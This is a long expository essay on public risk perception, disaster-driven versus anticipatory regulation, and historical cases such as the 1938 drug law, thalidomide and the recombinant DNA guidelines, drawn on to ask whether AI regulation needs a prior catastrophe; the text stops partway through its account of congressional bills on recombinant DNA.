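# Public Perception of AI Risk, Concrete Harm, and Political Support for Regulation

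## How people and governments judge dangers that have not yet done harm

Psychologists use the term "risk perception" for how likely and how bad people judge a danger to be, as opposed to its measured or expert-estimated size. Since the 1970s, psychologists and political scientists have studied how people form these judgements and how much they influence governments, mostly in cases of nuclear power, storms, floods and earthquakes. This research is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because people often claim that governments will regulate advanced AI only after it has done visible damage, since the public does not act on dangers it has not experienced.

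The claim may be true of one public attitude but not another. Concern is worry about a risk. Support is the share of people who say they favour a policy when asked. Salience is how high something ranks among the issues that people want government to act on or would base their vote on. A person can think a flood likely, tell a pollster that the town should raise its levees, and then vote based on the price of petrol. That vote gives a politician little more reason to act on floods than the vote of someone who has never thought about them. Similarly, a poll showing that most people worry about AI doesn't establish whether any of them would change their vote because of it.

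Public concern about a danger can also fall quickly. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, cite two surveys of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina flooded the city in 2005. In late 2006, 30% of residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The first survey allowed two choices and the second only one, but that difference is unlikely to explain the whole drop. People may also have thought the repairs were already being handled.

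### Early rules and late rules

Anticipatory regulation sets rules before a technology has caused the harm they are meant to prevent. Reactive regulation responds to harm that has already happened. In a 1980 book, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, made the classic argument that regulating early is harder. While a technology is young, he argued, governments could still change its course, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

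A technology becomes harder to control as people build their lives and businesses around it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on forty years of experience with the dilemma, describes how groups that develop an interest in a product then resist controls on it. Countries had millions of polluting cars on the road before they started cleaning them up.

The article mainly argues that the dilemma is real but less severe than its strongest version suggests. New machines often cause harm in ways that are already understood. If a factory emits a known pollutant, regulators can predict the damage without understanding everything about the factory. The worst accidents in aviation and nuclear power are harder to predict because they are rare and have complex causes, but a small number of competent operators run these technologies, and engineers can build in several layers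 of protection. The article finds that control is harder when the mechanism of harm is new, when the risk depends on how people and institutions respond, or when the technology is a diffuse and loosely defined set of capabilities. General-purpose AI fits this description fairly well.

The optimistic reading, in which society lets the harm grow and then catches up, holds only if the damage is gradual and reversible, as the article concedes about nature. Genus and Stirling add that later writers tend to quote Collingridge's dilemma but leave out his remedies. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open, to prefer systems they could correct cheaply, and to stop any one technology from becoming too entrenched to change. These measures don't require a correct forecast of the harm, so they are a kind of anticipatory policy that his own argument doesn't rule out.

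### Fear without experience

Many people in the 1970s feared nuclear power even though it had done little harm. In *Rating the Risks*, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked experts and three groups of lay people to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk, give the safest a score of 10 and score the rest in proportion. The experts' scores closely followed the number of people each activity or technology killed in a year, but lay scores followed it only moderately. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, and a group of students both ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk, while members of the third group, the Active Club, ranked it eighth.

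The researchers then asked how much deadlier a disastrous year would be than an ordinary one. For nuclear power, almost 40% of respondents gave answers implying more than 10,000 deaths, and over a quarter implied 100,000 or more. The official American study of reactor safety at the time estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths. Whichever estimate was closer to the truth, the respondents were plainly judging what the technology might do rather than counting past victims.

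Slovic's team also had people rate each hazard on nine qualities, such as whether its risks were voluntary, familiar or delayed, and found that two underlying factors accounted for most of the pattern in the ratings. Slovic's later review, *Perception of risk* (1987), popularized the names "dread risk" and "unknown risk" for these factors. Hazards score high on dread if they seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and high on unknown risk if they are new, hard to observe and slow to show their effects. Dread matters more for politics, because the more of it people felt about a hazard, the more strictly they wanted that hazard regulated. Concern and support for regulation can therefore be high even when a hazard has killed few people or none.

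Other mental habits have the opposite effect. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) described the availability heuristic: people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works because common things are easier to recall, but it fails when something other than frequency makes a case memorable. *Availability*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, recounts a 1978 experiment in which people thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about sixteen times as many. They also thought homicide was more common than suicide, when suicide was twice as common. People have no examples to recall of a danger that has never struck, so it will tend to seem remote unless a vivid story or film provides one.

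Experience does not reliably correct the error, and can make it worse when events are rare. In the 2004 paper *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Haifa a set of choices between gambles. Half read the odds. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid before choosing one for real money.

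One of the problems resembles a decision about insurance. The students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned by pressing buttons. When the choice was between a certain gain of 3 points and a 10% chance of winning 32, 48% of those who read the odds took the chance, compared with 20% of those who pressed buttons. People who learned from experience acted as if the rare event mattered less than its probability warranted. The stakes were tiny (32 points were worth 64 cents), but the gap between the groups averaged 36 percentage points over the six problems.

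The main reason was that students took small samples, typically pressing the buttons about 15 times per problem. Seventy-eight percent of students saw the rare event less often than its true odds predict, and many never saw it.

The arithmetic carries over to real hazards. Take a valley with a 2% chance of a serious flood each year, and suppose that one year's weather has no bearing on the next. The chance of a dry year is 0.98, so the chance of ten dry years in a row is

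0.98 × 0.98 × … (ten times) = 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82.

A family that has lived there for a decade has about an 82% chance of having seen no flood, just as if the valley had no flood risk. After thirty years the chance is still about 55%. Asking the neighbours does not help much, because a flood that misses one house in the valley usually misses the others.

Sampling explains only part of the gap. In later experiments, the gap remained even when people had seen the rare event as often as its true odds implied. When asked, participants also overestimated the event's probability, yet they kept choosing as if it were negligible. This closely resembles a public that reports alarm in surveys and does nothing about it, though laboratory gambles are very different from elections.

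It is less clear how this applies to a catastrophe that has never happened. People know such an event only from description, and prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, holds that people give too much weight to small probabilities that are described to them. That would help explain the fear of nuclear reactors. But people who use a technology every day without incident also build up reassuring experience of it, which may slowly outweigh the description.

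Research on climate change tests these ideas outside the laboratory. If people fail to support climate policy because they haven't experienced the harm, living through extreme weather should increase their support. Peter Howe and colleagues reviewed 73 papers in 2019 and found mixed evidence, with some support for a weak effect. Where researchers find a clear effect, it often depends on people's politics. Chad Hazlett and Matto Mildenberger found that Californians living within 5 kilometres of a recent wildfire became 5 to 6 percentage points more likely to vote for costly climate measures, but mainly in Democratic areas and hardly at all in Republican ones. Americans who live in wildfire areas or on hurricane-prone coasts are also no more willing than others to support spending on disaster preparedness.

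### How a problem reaches the top of the pile

Public worry about a danger is not enough to produce a law, because legislatures have more problems than they have time to address. The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of how they choose among them, which DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) summarise in *During Disaster*. He described three streams that run more or less independently. The problem stream contains the troubles competing for officials' attention. The policy stream contains proposals that experts and campaigners have already worked out. The politics stream consists of who holds power, what interest groups want and what politicians take the national mood to be. When the three meet, a policy window opens, which is a short period in which a law can pass. A legislature may miss it if it has a crisis but no proposal, or an excellent proposal but no political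 appetite for it.

Problems often go unnoticed until something draws attention to them, and Kingdon called one kind of trigger a focusing event. Thomas Birkland made the idea precise enough to test. He defined a *potential* focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, affects an identifiable place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at practically the same time. Under this definition a near miss can count, which matters for AI, where people use the term "warning shot" for an event that reveals a danger without causing a catastrophe.

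The word "potential" is needed because, as Birkland found, many disasters fail to set off the kind of mobilisation that changes what government works on, and nobody can tell beforehand which ones will. His *After Disaster* (1997) compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The wreck of the oil tanker Exxon Valdez in 1989 polluted the Alaskan coast in front of cameras and ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill law. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island produced far fewer concrete results, because its effects were hard to see and the two sides on nuclear power had long held fixed positions. DeLeo and colleagues add school shootings, which draw intense attention but seldom lead to laws, partly because each side uses the attention to promote its own account of the problem. They also cite research suggesting that single events tend not to create opportunities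 for policy change, but that several in succession do.

Birkland's later book, *Lessons of Disaster*, lists conditions that help turn awareness into policy: media attention, importance to a large part of the public, groups that campaign on the issue, and ideas that already exist when the disaster happens. Campaigners can work on three of these in advance instead of relying on a disaster alone to bring about policy, since the disaster is the least predictable part of the process.

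A law passed in response to a disaster may have little to do with preventing another. DeLeo and colleagues examined eleven federal laws that Congress enacted in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic and found that they provided economic relief, paid for testing and care, and loosened rules for existing programmes. None set out to prevent the next pandemic, although the researchers were writing while the emergency was still going on. Lawmakers can also draw the wrong lesson from a disaster. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) into a new Department of Homeland Security and shifted attention towards terrorism. Birkland argues in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* that the attacks gave little reason for this overhaul, because the emergency response in New York and at the Pentagon had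 gone reasonably well, and that the overhaul left the country less able to deal with natural disasters.

### What voters pay for

Politicians might still invest in prevention if voters thanked them for it. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra tested whether American voters do, using the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For almost every county in the country they combined the vote for the president's party with federal spending on disaster relief (mostly payments after the event), federal spending on preparedness (flood control, for example) and the damage that disasters had caused. In simplified form, they estimated

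vote share = county effect + year effect + *a* × damage + *b* × relief + *c* × preparedness + *d* × previous vote share + error.

The county effect controls for permanent differences between counties, such as lying on a hurricane coast, and the year effect controls for anything that affected the whole country that year, such as a recession. The remaining variation shows whether the president's party did better in a county when that county got more money than usual. Spending enters as the logarithm of dollars per person plus one, so an extra dollar counts for less where spending is already high.

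For relief spending, the estimate of *b* was 0.454, with a standard error of 0.133, which is strong evidence of a real effect. Raising a county's relief spending from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points there, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. For preparedness spending, the estimate of *c* was −0.136, with a standard error of 0.104, so there was no detectable reward from voters and, if anything, a loss of votes.

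Yet disaster preparedness was far better value than relief. A 1% rise in preparedness spending over two election cycles, about $6.7 million, was associated with 0.105% less damage in the next cycle, about $49 million, or a little over $7 saved per dollar spent. Counting later years, and after adjusting for interest and depreciation, Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness was worth about $15. This is an average, and the next project would probably return less because governments tend to do the most urgent ones first. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent about $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

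Part of the explanation is the preparedness paradox, in which successful prevention looks unnecessary because it leaves no visible harm. A family knows what the government did for it when it receives a cheque after a flood, but it cannot see a flood that a levee held back. In the late 1990s, FEMA's Project Impact gave communities grants to prepare for disasters. People credited the programme with limiting the damage from an earthquake near Seattle in February 2001, but the Bush administration cancelled it on the day of the earthquake. Birkland notes that the administration could plausibly dismiss the programme because hardly anyone had measured its effects.

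I would be too quick, however, to read the voting results as proof that people ignore the future.

Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded disaster relief only when it was paid directly to individuals. They did not reward relief spent on collective purposes, such as clearing debris, or spending on preparedness. Since only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, the data cannot show whether voters dislike prevention or just like direct payments. Voters also responded no more to money spent in the year before an election than to money spent earlier in the term, whereas short-sighted voters would respond more to recent spending.

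*Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, 2022) reports a national survey experiment that found the public as interested in preparedness as in relief. This differs from the election returns, but both results can be right, because the survey measured support and the returns measured something closer to salience. People may favour flood defences when a researcher mentions them but not think about them when they vote. If so, public opposition is less of an obstacle to early action than voters' failure to punish delay.

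### The disasters nobody remembers

California's response to Hurricane Katrina seems at first to show that harm leads to prevention. In January 2005, experts were calling the weak levees of the state's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", but no large-scale action followed. Katrina struck the Gulf Coast that August. In 2006, Californians approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control with 64% of the vote. Support was 67% in Los Angeles County, which stood to gain little directly. The supporters' ballot argument cited Katrina.

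Healy and Malhotra's county data, by contrast, show no significant response of preparedness spending to disaster damage, even though official policy in the early years directed some of that money to places that had just been hit. Katrina, the case people remember, was an exception. Relief spending rose by about 0.07% for each 1% rise in damage. Events causing at least $50,000 of damage occurred in 95% of the county-election periods.

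Nearly every argument about whether regulation needs a catastrophe has a selection problem. People can easily list famous disasters that led to laws, such as the births of children injured by thalidomide, which preceded the American drug law of 1962. They forget disasters that didn't lead to laws. They also forget laws passed without a disaster, because no photograph or anniversary marks the harm those laws may have prevented.

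Studying only the disasters that led to laws can be badly misleading. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of 100 disasters lead to a law within two years, and that 8 of 100 comparable periods without a disaster also produce one. Someone who studies only those ten disasters will find a disaster before every law and conclude that disasters are necessary. Across all 200 cases, a disaster raised the chance of a law from 8% to 10%, and 8 of the 18 laws passed without a disaster.

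Even in a famous case, the order of events does not establish what caused what. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, the year after the Exxon Valdez ran aground, but its members had already been fighting over oil spill legislation for fourteen years. The spill very probably led Congress to pass the law sooner, but it is much harder to say how much sooner, or whether Congress would have passed anything comparable without those years of debate.

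## American drug law after the poisonings of 1937 and the thalidomide births

Congress twice strengthened American drug law after a medicine caused widespread harm, and both times a reform bill was already before Congress when the harm became known. In the autumn of 1937 a liquid medicine killed more than 100 people, and the following June Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects abroad, Congress also required proof that drugs worked. People who argue that regulation needs a disaster often cite these laws, but the disasters account only for what the pending bills would not have achieved without them.

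### A law that did not forbid poison

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned "adulterated" and "misbranded" products. Cavers notes in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that it did not ban harmful drugs. A company could sell a lethal medicine as long as the drug met its own standard of strength and the label broke no rule, and the company didn't have to test the drug first.

Officials also struggled to stop false cures. The Supreme Court ruled in 1911 that the ban on misbranding did not cover claims about what a drug could treat. Congress amended the law the next year but made the government prove that the seller meant to swindle people, so a seller who sincerely believed in a useless remedy could go free. A court acquitted the maker of Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed sold to diabetics. It took the government ten years and $75,000 to get false tuberculosis claims removed from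 the label of another product, which had started out as a horse liniment.

Reform began in 1933. Walter Campbell, the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), described the law's weaknesses to Rexford Tugwell, an assistant secretary of agriculture, and by that afternoon Tugwell had President Roosevelt's permission to revise the law, according to the FDA's *1938—The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1981). A small group of officials and outside lawyers, including Cavers, wrote a bill in about ten weeks. Senator Royal Copeland, a physician, introduced it on June 12, 1933, and later admitted that he had not read all of it.

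Drug makers said the bill would take away Americans' right to treat themselves. Publishers feared for their advertising revenue, and apple growers feared limits on the lead and arsenic that insecticides left on fruit. The main public support came from national women's organisations. Federal law barred the FDA from spending money to lobby Congress, so the agency assembled an exhibit of products it could not stop under the 1906 Act, which a reporter called the "Chamber of Horrors". According to the FDA's *Part II*, the exhibit included an eyelash dye that had permanently blinded at least one woman and a radium tonic that killed its users slowly.

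These injuries were visible and a bill was ready to address them, but Congress still did not enact it. The Senate passed versions in May 1935 and March 1937, and the House passed one in June 1936. The two chambers could not agree on whether the FDA or the Federal Trade Commission should police advertising, and the House rejected a last-minute compromise by 190 votes to 70. When the poisonings began, the latest version had been pending in the House since March.

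### Less than six gallons

Doctors gave sulfanilamide, a new and very effective drug against streptococcal infections, as a tablet or powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers wanted a liquid. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical used as antifreeze. Ballentine (1981) recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that the company checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, then shipped it across the country as Elixir Sulfanilamide. A few animal tests or a look at published studies of the solvent would have revealed the danger.

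Doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported the first deaths to the American Medical Association (AMA) on October 11, 1937. The AMA's laboratory identified the solvent as the poison. The FDA learned of the deaths on October 14 and assigned nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to find the remaining bottles. They searched order slips, tracked down travelling salesmen and in one case recovered a bottle from a grave, where a family had left it according to custom. They recovered 234 gallons and one pint of the 240 gallons made, and patients had taken the rest.

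The death toll varies slightly between accounts. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* counts 105 deaths, 71 of them adults and 34 children, while Gaw (2015), in *Drugs that will take little lives*, gives 107 and describes the victims as mostly children. If the first count is right, children were a minority of the dead, though most retellings focus on them.

The FDA could seize the medicine only because of its name. "Elixir" meant a solution in alcohol, and this one contained no alcohol, so the label was false. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal ground to act. The company paid $26,100 in fines. Campbell complained publicly that his agency had to proceed on a "technical and trivial charge of misbranding" and called for a comprehensive new law.

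### What the deaths added to the bill

Within weeks Copeland introduced a separate bill to control new drugs, and Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky introduced a fuller version. A House committee added Chapman's version to the main bill. Under this section a manufacturer had to send the government its safety studies, the drug's ingredients, its manufacturing methods, and the proposed label. Officials could refuse the application if the drug looked unsafe or the tests were inadequate. If they did not act within 60 days, which they could extend to 180, the company could start selling the drug.

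Cavers thought it quite possible that the poisonings would have happened even if Congress had passed one of the earlier bills, including the 1933 original. Those bills would have let the FDA seize the elixir as a dangerous drug, but only once it was on sale. The 1933 drafters had worked within the existing system, in which the FDA looked for violations after they occurred. Cavers believed that a broad licensing system would have been politically impossible and doubted that officials had the science to run one. Yet on May 5, 1938, the Senate passed Copeland's new-drug bill without debate. The clearest change the deaths brought about was advance checks on new drugs, which took effect as soon as Roosevelt signed the Act on June 25. Most of the other provisions took effect a year later.

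The Act's other provisions had little to do with the elixir, although the law is commonly described as a response to it. They covered cosmetics and medical devices, set enforceable standards for food (including how full a package must be), authorised factory inspections and let the FDA ask courts for injunctions. Congress had been arguing about such measures since 1933 and added the new-drug section late.

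Even after more than 100 deaths, reformers did not get everything else they wanted. In January 1938, three months after the first reports from Tulsa, the House voted 107 to 10 for a bill that left drug advertising with the Federal Trade Commission. The FDA's supporters had failed to add fines for false advertisements. That spring the apple growers persuaded a House committee to let any one of more than 80 federal district courts suspend a food or drug regulation for the whole country. Henry Wallace, the secretary of agriculture, whose department was in charge of drug safety, wrote that it would be better to keep the old law than to pass the bill with this provision. The House passed it anyway on June 1, and negotiators from the two chambers then softened the provision enough to save the bill.

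### How much of the law came from the tragedy?

In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), Carpenter and Sin use the 1938 Act to examine a common belief about where regulation comes from, which they call the tragedy narrative. In this narrative, a dramatic event shows what can go wrong in an unregulated market, the public becomes angry, and elected officials respond with rules. It competes with capture theory, which holds that industries obtain regulation that serves their own interests.

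Carpenter thinks the narrative leaves out the FDA and its allies in Congress, who were the main drivers of the changes in both 1938 and 1962. The magazine Asterisk reports his view that observers wrongly conclude that "catastrophe itself is the mother of U.S. pharmaceutical policy". Even before the elixir went on sale, the agency had wanted the power to approve drugs, and it shaped how the public understood the deaths.

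Evidence from 1938 supports him on the weakest part of the tragedy narrative, the claim that the public was angry. The FDA's official history says a public outcry propelled the bill through Congress. But Cavers, writing five months after the Act passed, says the bill never attracted widespread public attention, and that consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had become of it. The *New York Times* seems to have put the bill on its front page only once in five years, because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Asterisk describes news coverage of the poisonings as limited, whereas Gaw says a photograph of one victim, six-year-old Joan Nidiffer, appeared in many newspapers.

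These accounts can be reconciled, because someone could read about Joan Nidiffer with horror and never learn that a drug bill was before the House. Officials did connect the deaths to the legislation. On November 16, 1937, the Senate asked the Department of Agriculture for a full report on the deaths. In it, the department presented the deaths as avoidable and argued for a change in the law. It included the photograph and a letter in which Joan's mother begged Roosevelt to stop such sales, so the legislators who had to vote were shown one family's grief, whatever the wider public thought.

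It is harder to say what Congress would have done without the deaths. Cavers says there was "seldom reason to doubt" that some new law would pass, because the industries expected one and were mainly trying to keep it weak. He had helped write the original bill, admitted he was a biased judge, and was writing with hindsight, but both chambers had passed versions of the bill before the deaths. The deaths probably made the law pass sooner and almost certainly account for its new-drug section, but the case that Congress would have passed nothing without them is weak.

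Other drugs had harmed people without getting this response. Campbell reminded the public in 1937 that dinitrophenol had been killing and blinding people for some years, and that cinchophen, a treatment for rheumatism, had caused fatal liver damage. These injuries came gradually and did not produce a nationwide search for one company's bottles. People who study only the disasters that led to laws miss such cases.

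### Kefauver, Kelsey and thalidomide

The law of 1962 began as an attempt to make medicine cheaper. The Federal Trade Commission published a study of the antibiotics business in 1958, when drug prices were becoming a strain on Americans (Wilkening, 2019, *The price of pills*). The next year Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee opened hearings on the drug industry. His bill aimed to reduce prices and increase government control over drug companies, but according to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, it lacked enough support in the Senate. Kefauver later said that it was losing momentum.

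Thalidomide had become a popular sleeping pill in West Germany, and doctors in dozens of countries recommended it for morning sickness. On November 20, 1961, the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz told a medical meeting that he suspected the drug was causing severe malformations in newborns. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide.

In 1960, the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide. The application went to Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer who had helped with the animal experiments on Elixir Sulfanilamide as a graduate student in 1937. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* describes how she noticed German reports of side effects and asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. She never approved the application, and her authority to withhold approval came from the new-drug section that Congress had added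 after the elixir deaths.

The 1938 Act put few controls on drugs that companies gave out for testing. While its application to sell thalidomide was pending, Richardson-Merrell distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. At least 207 of those patients were pregnant, and 17 later reported having babies with deformities. To revive his bill, Senator Kefauver alerted the press to thalidomide's effects in July 1962, and President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments on October 10.

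| | 1938 Act | 1962 Amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Reform effort under way | June 1933 (bill introduced) | 1959 (Senate hearings) |
| Harm becomes known | October 11, 1937 | November 20, 1961 in Germany; July 1962 in the American press campaign |
| President signs | June 25, 1938 | October 10, 1962 |
| Time from harm to law | About 8½ months | About 10½ months from Lenz's announcement; about 3 from the press campaign |
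| Time from start of effort to law | 5 years | About 3 years |

Both laws seem to have passed quickly when measured from the harm, but about 86% of the time between the 1933 bill's introduction and Roosevelt's signature came before the first reported death from the elixir.

The amendments required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. A company now needed the FDA's approval to market a drug, and could no longer go ahead just because the agency had not objected. Before testing a drug on people, a company had to give the FDA the results of earlier tests, its plan for the study and the qualifications of the doctors involved. It then had to monitor the study and report its findings, and the doctors had to record who received the drug.

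The amendments' testing rules directly address the thalidomide episode, but the requirement to prove effectiveness does not, since thalidomide was an effective sedative and could have met it. The bill was originally meant to lower prices, but most of the measures for doing so were dropped before it became law. Opponents argued that the cost of proving effectiveness would raise prices. The FDA approved an average of 46.2 new single-drug products a year before the amendments and 15.7 a year in the decade after, though those figures alone cannot show how many useful medicines patients lost.

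*Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, a recent critique of animal testing, calls the requirements of 1938 and 1962 "crisis-driven regulatory panic". It notes that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in pregnant rats and mice, so the usual animal tests would have missed the danger. That is a serious objection to relying on those tests, but "panic" is a less convincing description of how the laws came about, because Congress had worked on the 1938 law for five years and the 1962 law for about three. The description best fits the new-drug section of the 1938 law, which Congress added within months of the poisonings, and the Senate passed Copeland's version without debate. Kelsey later used the same section to keep thalidomide off the American market.

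Americans could see what Kelsey's refusal had prevented because other countries had sold thalidomide. Without that evidence, her decision might have been an ordinary example of the preparedness paradox. The 17 thalidomide births in the United States also made the harm hard to dismiss as a foreign problem. Congress acted mainly on a near miss, which suggests that a country can learn from harm elsewhere if the harm is easy to recognise and somebody draws attention to it.

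### What made these harms usable

Both disasters had victims whom people could picture and a cause that doctors could name. The AMA's laboratory traced the 1937 deaths to a single ingredient, and Lenz found that half the parents he questioned about thalidomide reported using it. Many drug injuries are harder to trace to a drug. A diabetic who took Banbar, a remedy made from horsetail weed, instead of insulin would die of diabetes, and nobody could tell from the death alone that Banbar had played a part.

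Reformers also had a bill and people who knew how to revise it. Copeland consulted the FDA on amendments for years. The women's organisations kept working on the bill after other consumer advocates had dismissed it as hopelessly weak, and in 1937 fourteen of these organisations submitted a detailed criticism of the Senate's version. Without that work, the elixir might have led only to a short law about new drugs or a ban on one solvent.

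A large disaster was the least necessary of these conditions, at least for rules on food. In 1949 the FDA's commissioner, Paul Dunbar, raised the problem of untested chemicals in food with a friendly congressman, Frank Keefe of Wisconsin. Keefe introduced a resolution to investigate, and a committee held hearings for two years. Congress then passed laws on pesticides in 1954, food additives in 1958 and colourings in 1960, which together required safety checks before anyone could add a substance to the food supply. The FDA's history traces all three laws to the committee's work and mentions no mass poisoning as a cause.

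## Recombinant DNA and rules written before any accident

In the 1970s, scientists and American officials restricted a new technique, recombinant DNA, before it had injured anyone. Eleven researchers called for a pause in certain experiments in July 1974, and an international conference agreed on precautions the following February. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, made detailed safety rules a condition of its grants. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, then passed its own ordinance. Congress considered extending the NIH rules to every laboratory in the country but never did. The case is good evidence that a funder and a city can act without a disaster, but it offers little evidence that a national legislature will.

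### Foreign genes in a gut bacterium

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined from different sources. By the early 1970s they could cut DNA at chosen points with enzymes that left "sticky" ends, which let a piece from one organism attach to a piece from another. They could then link a gene to a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply, and put it into a bacterium. By 1974 they had done this with DNA from a frog and a fruit fly. They hoped to make bacteria produce useful substances such as human insulin.

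The usual host for recombinant DNA was *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), which lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. Researchers worried that a laboratory strain carrying genes for a toxin or antibiotic resistance, or part of a tumour virus, might infect someone and spread.

Scientists at a 1973 conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to consider the danger, and the academy set up a committee under Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to the journal *Science*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. They asked only for care with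 other animal DNA. They also requested an NIH advisory committee and an international meeting, and admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

Many scientists disliked the request, but all of them complied with it, according to Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*.

### Matching the precautions to the risk

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, with lawyers, officials and journalists present. They decided that most recombinant DNA research should resume, with stricter precautions for experiments with higher estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* describes four levels of containment.

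| Level | Intended for | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists could assess accurately and expected to be very small | Laboratory coats, prompt disinfection, no eating or smoking |
| Low | New kinds of organism unlikely to be more harmful or harder to treat | No pipetting by mouth, entry for laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | A real chance of creating something that causes disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, hosts that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
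| High | Potentially severe disease or ecological disruption | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, hosts tested to grow only in the laboratory |

The most inventive part of the scheme was the use of weakened host bacteria, which would probably die if a technician carried them out of the lab on a sleeve. The participants expected these bacteria to make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude, but insisted that researchers test them first. The participants also ruled out some experiments altogether, including the cloning of toxin genes and of DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. They wanted the strictest rules at the start, and accepted that many of the hazards might prove smaller than they suspected.

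NIH turned the scheme into guidelines, with laboratories graded from P1 to P4, and released them on June 23, 1976, less than two years after the letter. The guidelines were not a law, and at first they bound only research that NIH supported, according to Johnson (1982) in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*. Other federal agencies then applied them to their own grants, while most companies chose to comply. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* says instead that agencies compelled the few private laboratories to obey. Johnson's account fits better with the fact that members of Congress then spent two years trying to extend the guidelines to private work.

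### The mayor and the review board

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in the middle of Cambridge, and in February 1976 it announced a public meeting in the classified pages of a local newspaper. The notice described a renovation of space for biological research and did not mention recombinant DNA. Some of Harvard's biologists objected, a Boston weekly put the dispute on its cover in June, and the article reached Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had been picking fights with the university for years. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that Vellucci's lasting contribution was to treat the research as a matter of public health, over which Massachusetts cities already had broad powers.

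Vellucci asked at the hearings whether the work would be safer in a maximum-security laboratory far from any town. Time's *Doomsday* also quotes him as saying, "Something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein." That summer the city began a three-month moratorium. Scheffler says it covered all recombinant DNA work, but Time reports that Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) agreed to stop only P3 research.

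The council also appointed a review board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor. In January 1977 the board recommended letting the research go ahead under rules somewhat stricter than NIH's, and the council agreed in February over Vellucci's opposition. The ordinance banned P4 work and created a city committee to oversee the universities' own safety committees. David Baltimore, an MIT virologist who had signed the 1974 letter, complained that it forbade experiments NIH would have allowed. Still, a board made up largely of non-scientists had responded to a frightening and unproven danger by recommending regulation instead of a ban.

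Maryland and New York passed state laws on the research, acting ahead of Congress as California later did on AI.

### Why Congress passed nothing

Senator Edward Kennedy thought the scientists at Asilomar had been making public policy "in private". His bill for a commission to study new science, including recombinant DNA, passed the Senate in May 1976 but died in the House. Spivak, Cohen and Adashi (2017), in *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context*, count 14 bills between the release of the guidelines and the end of 1978.

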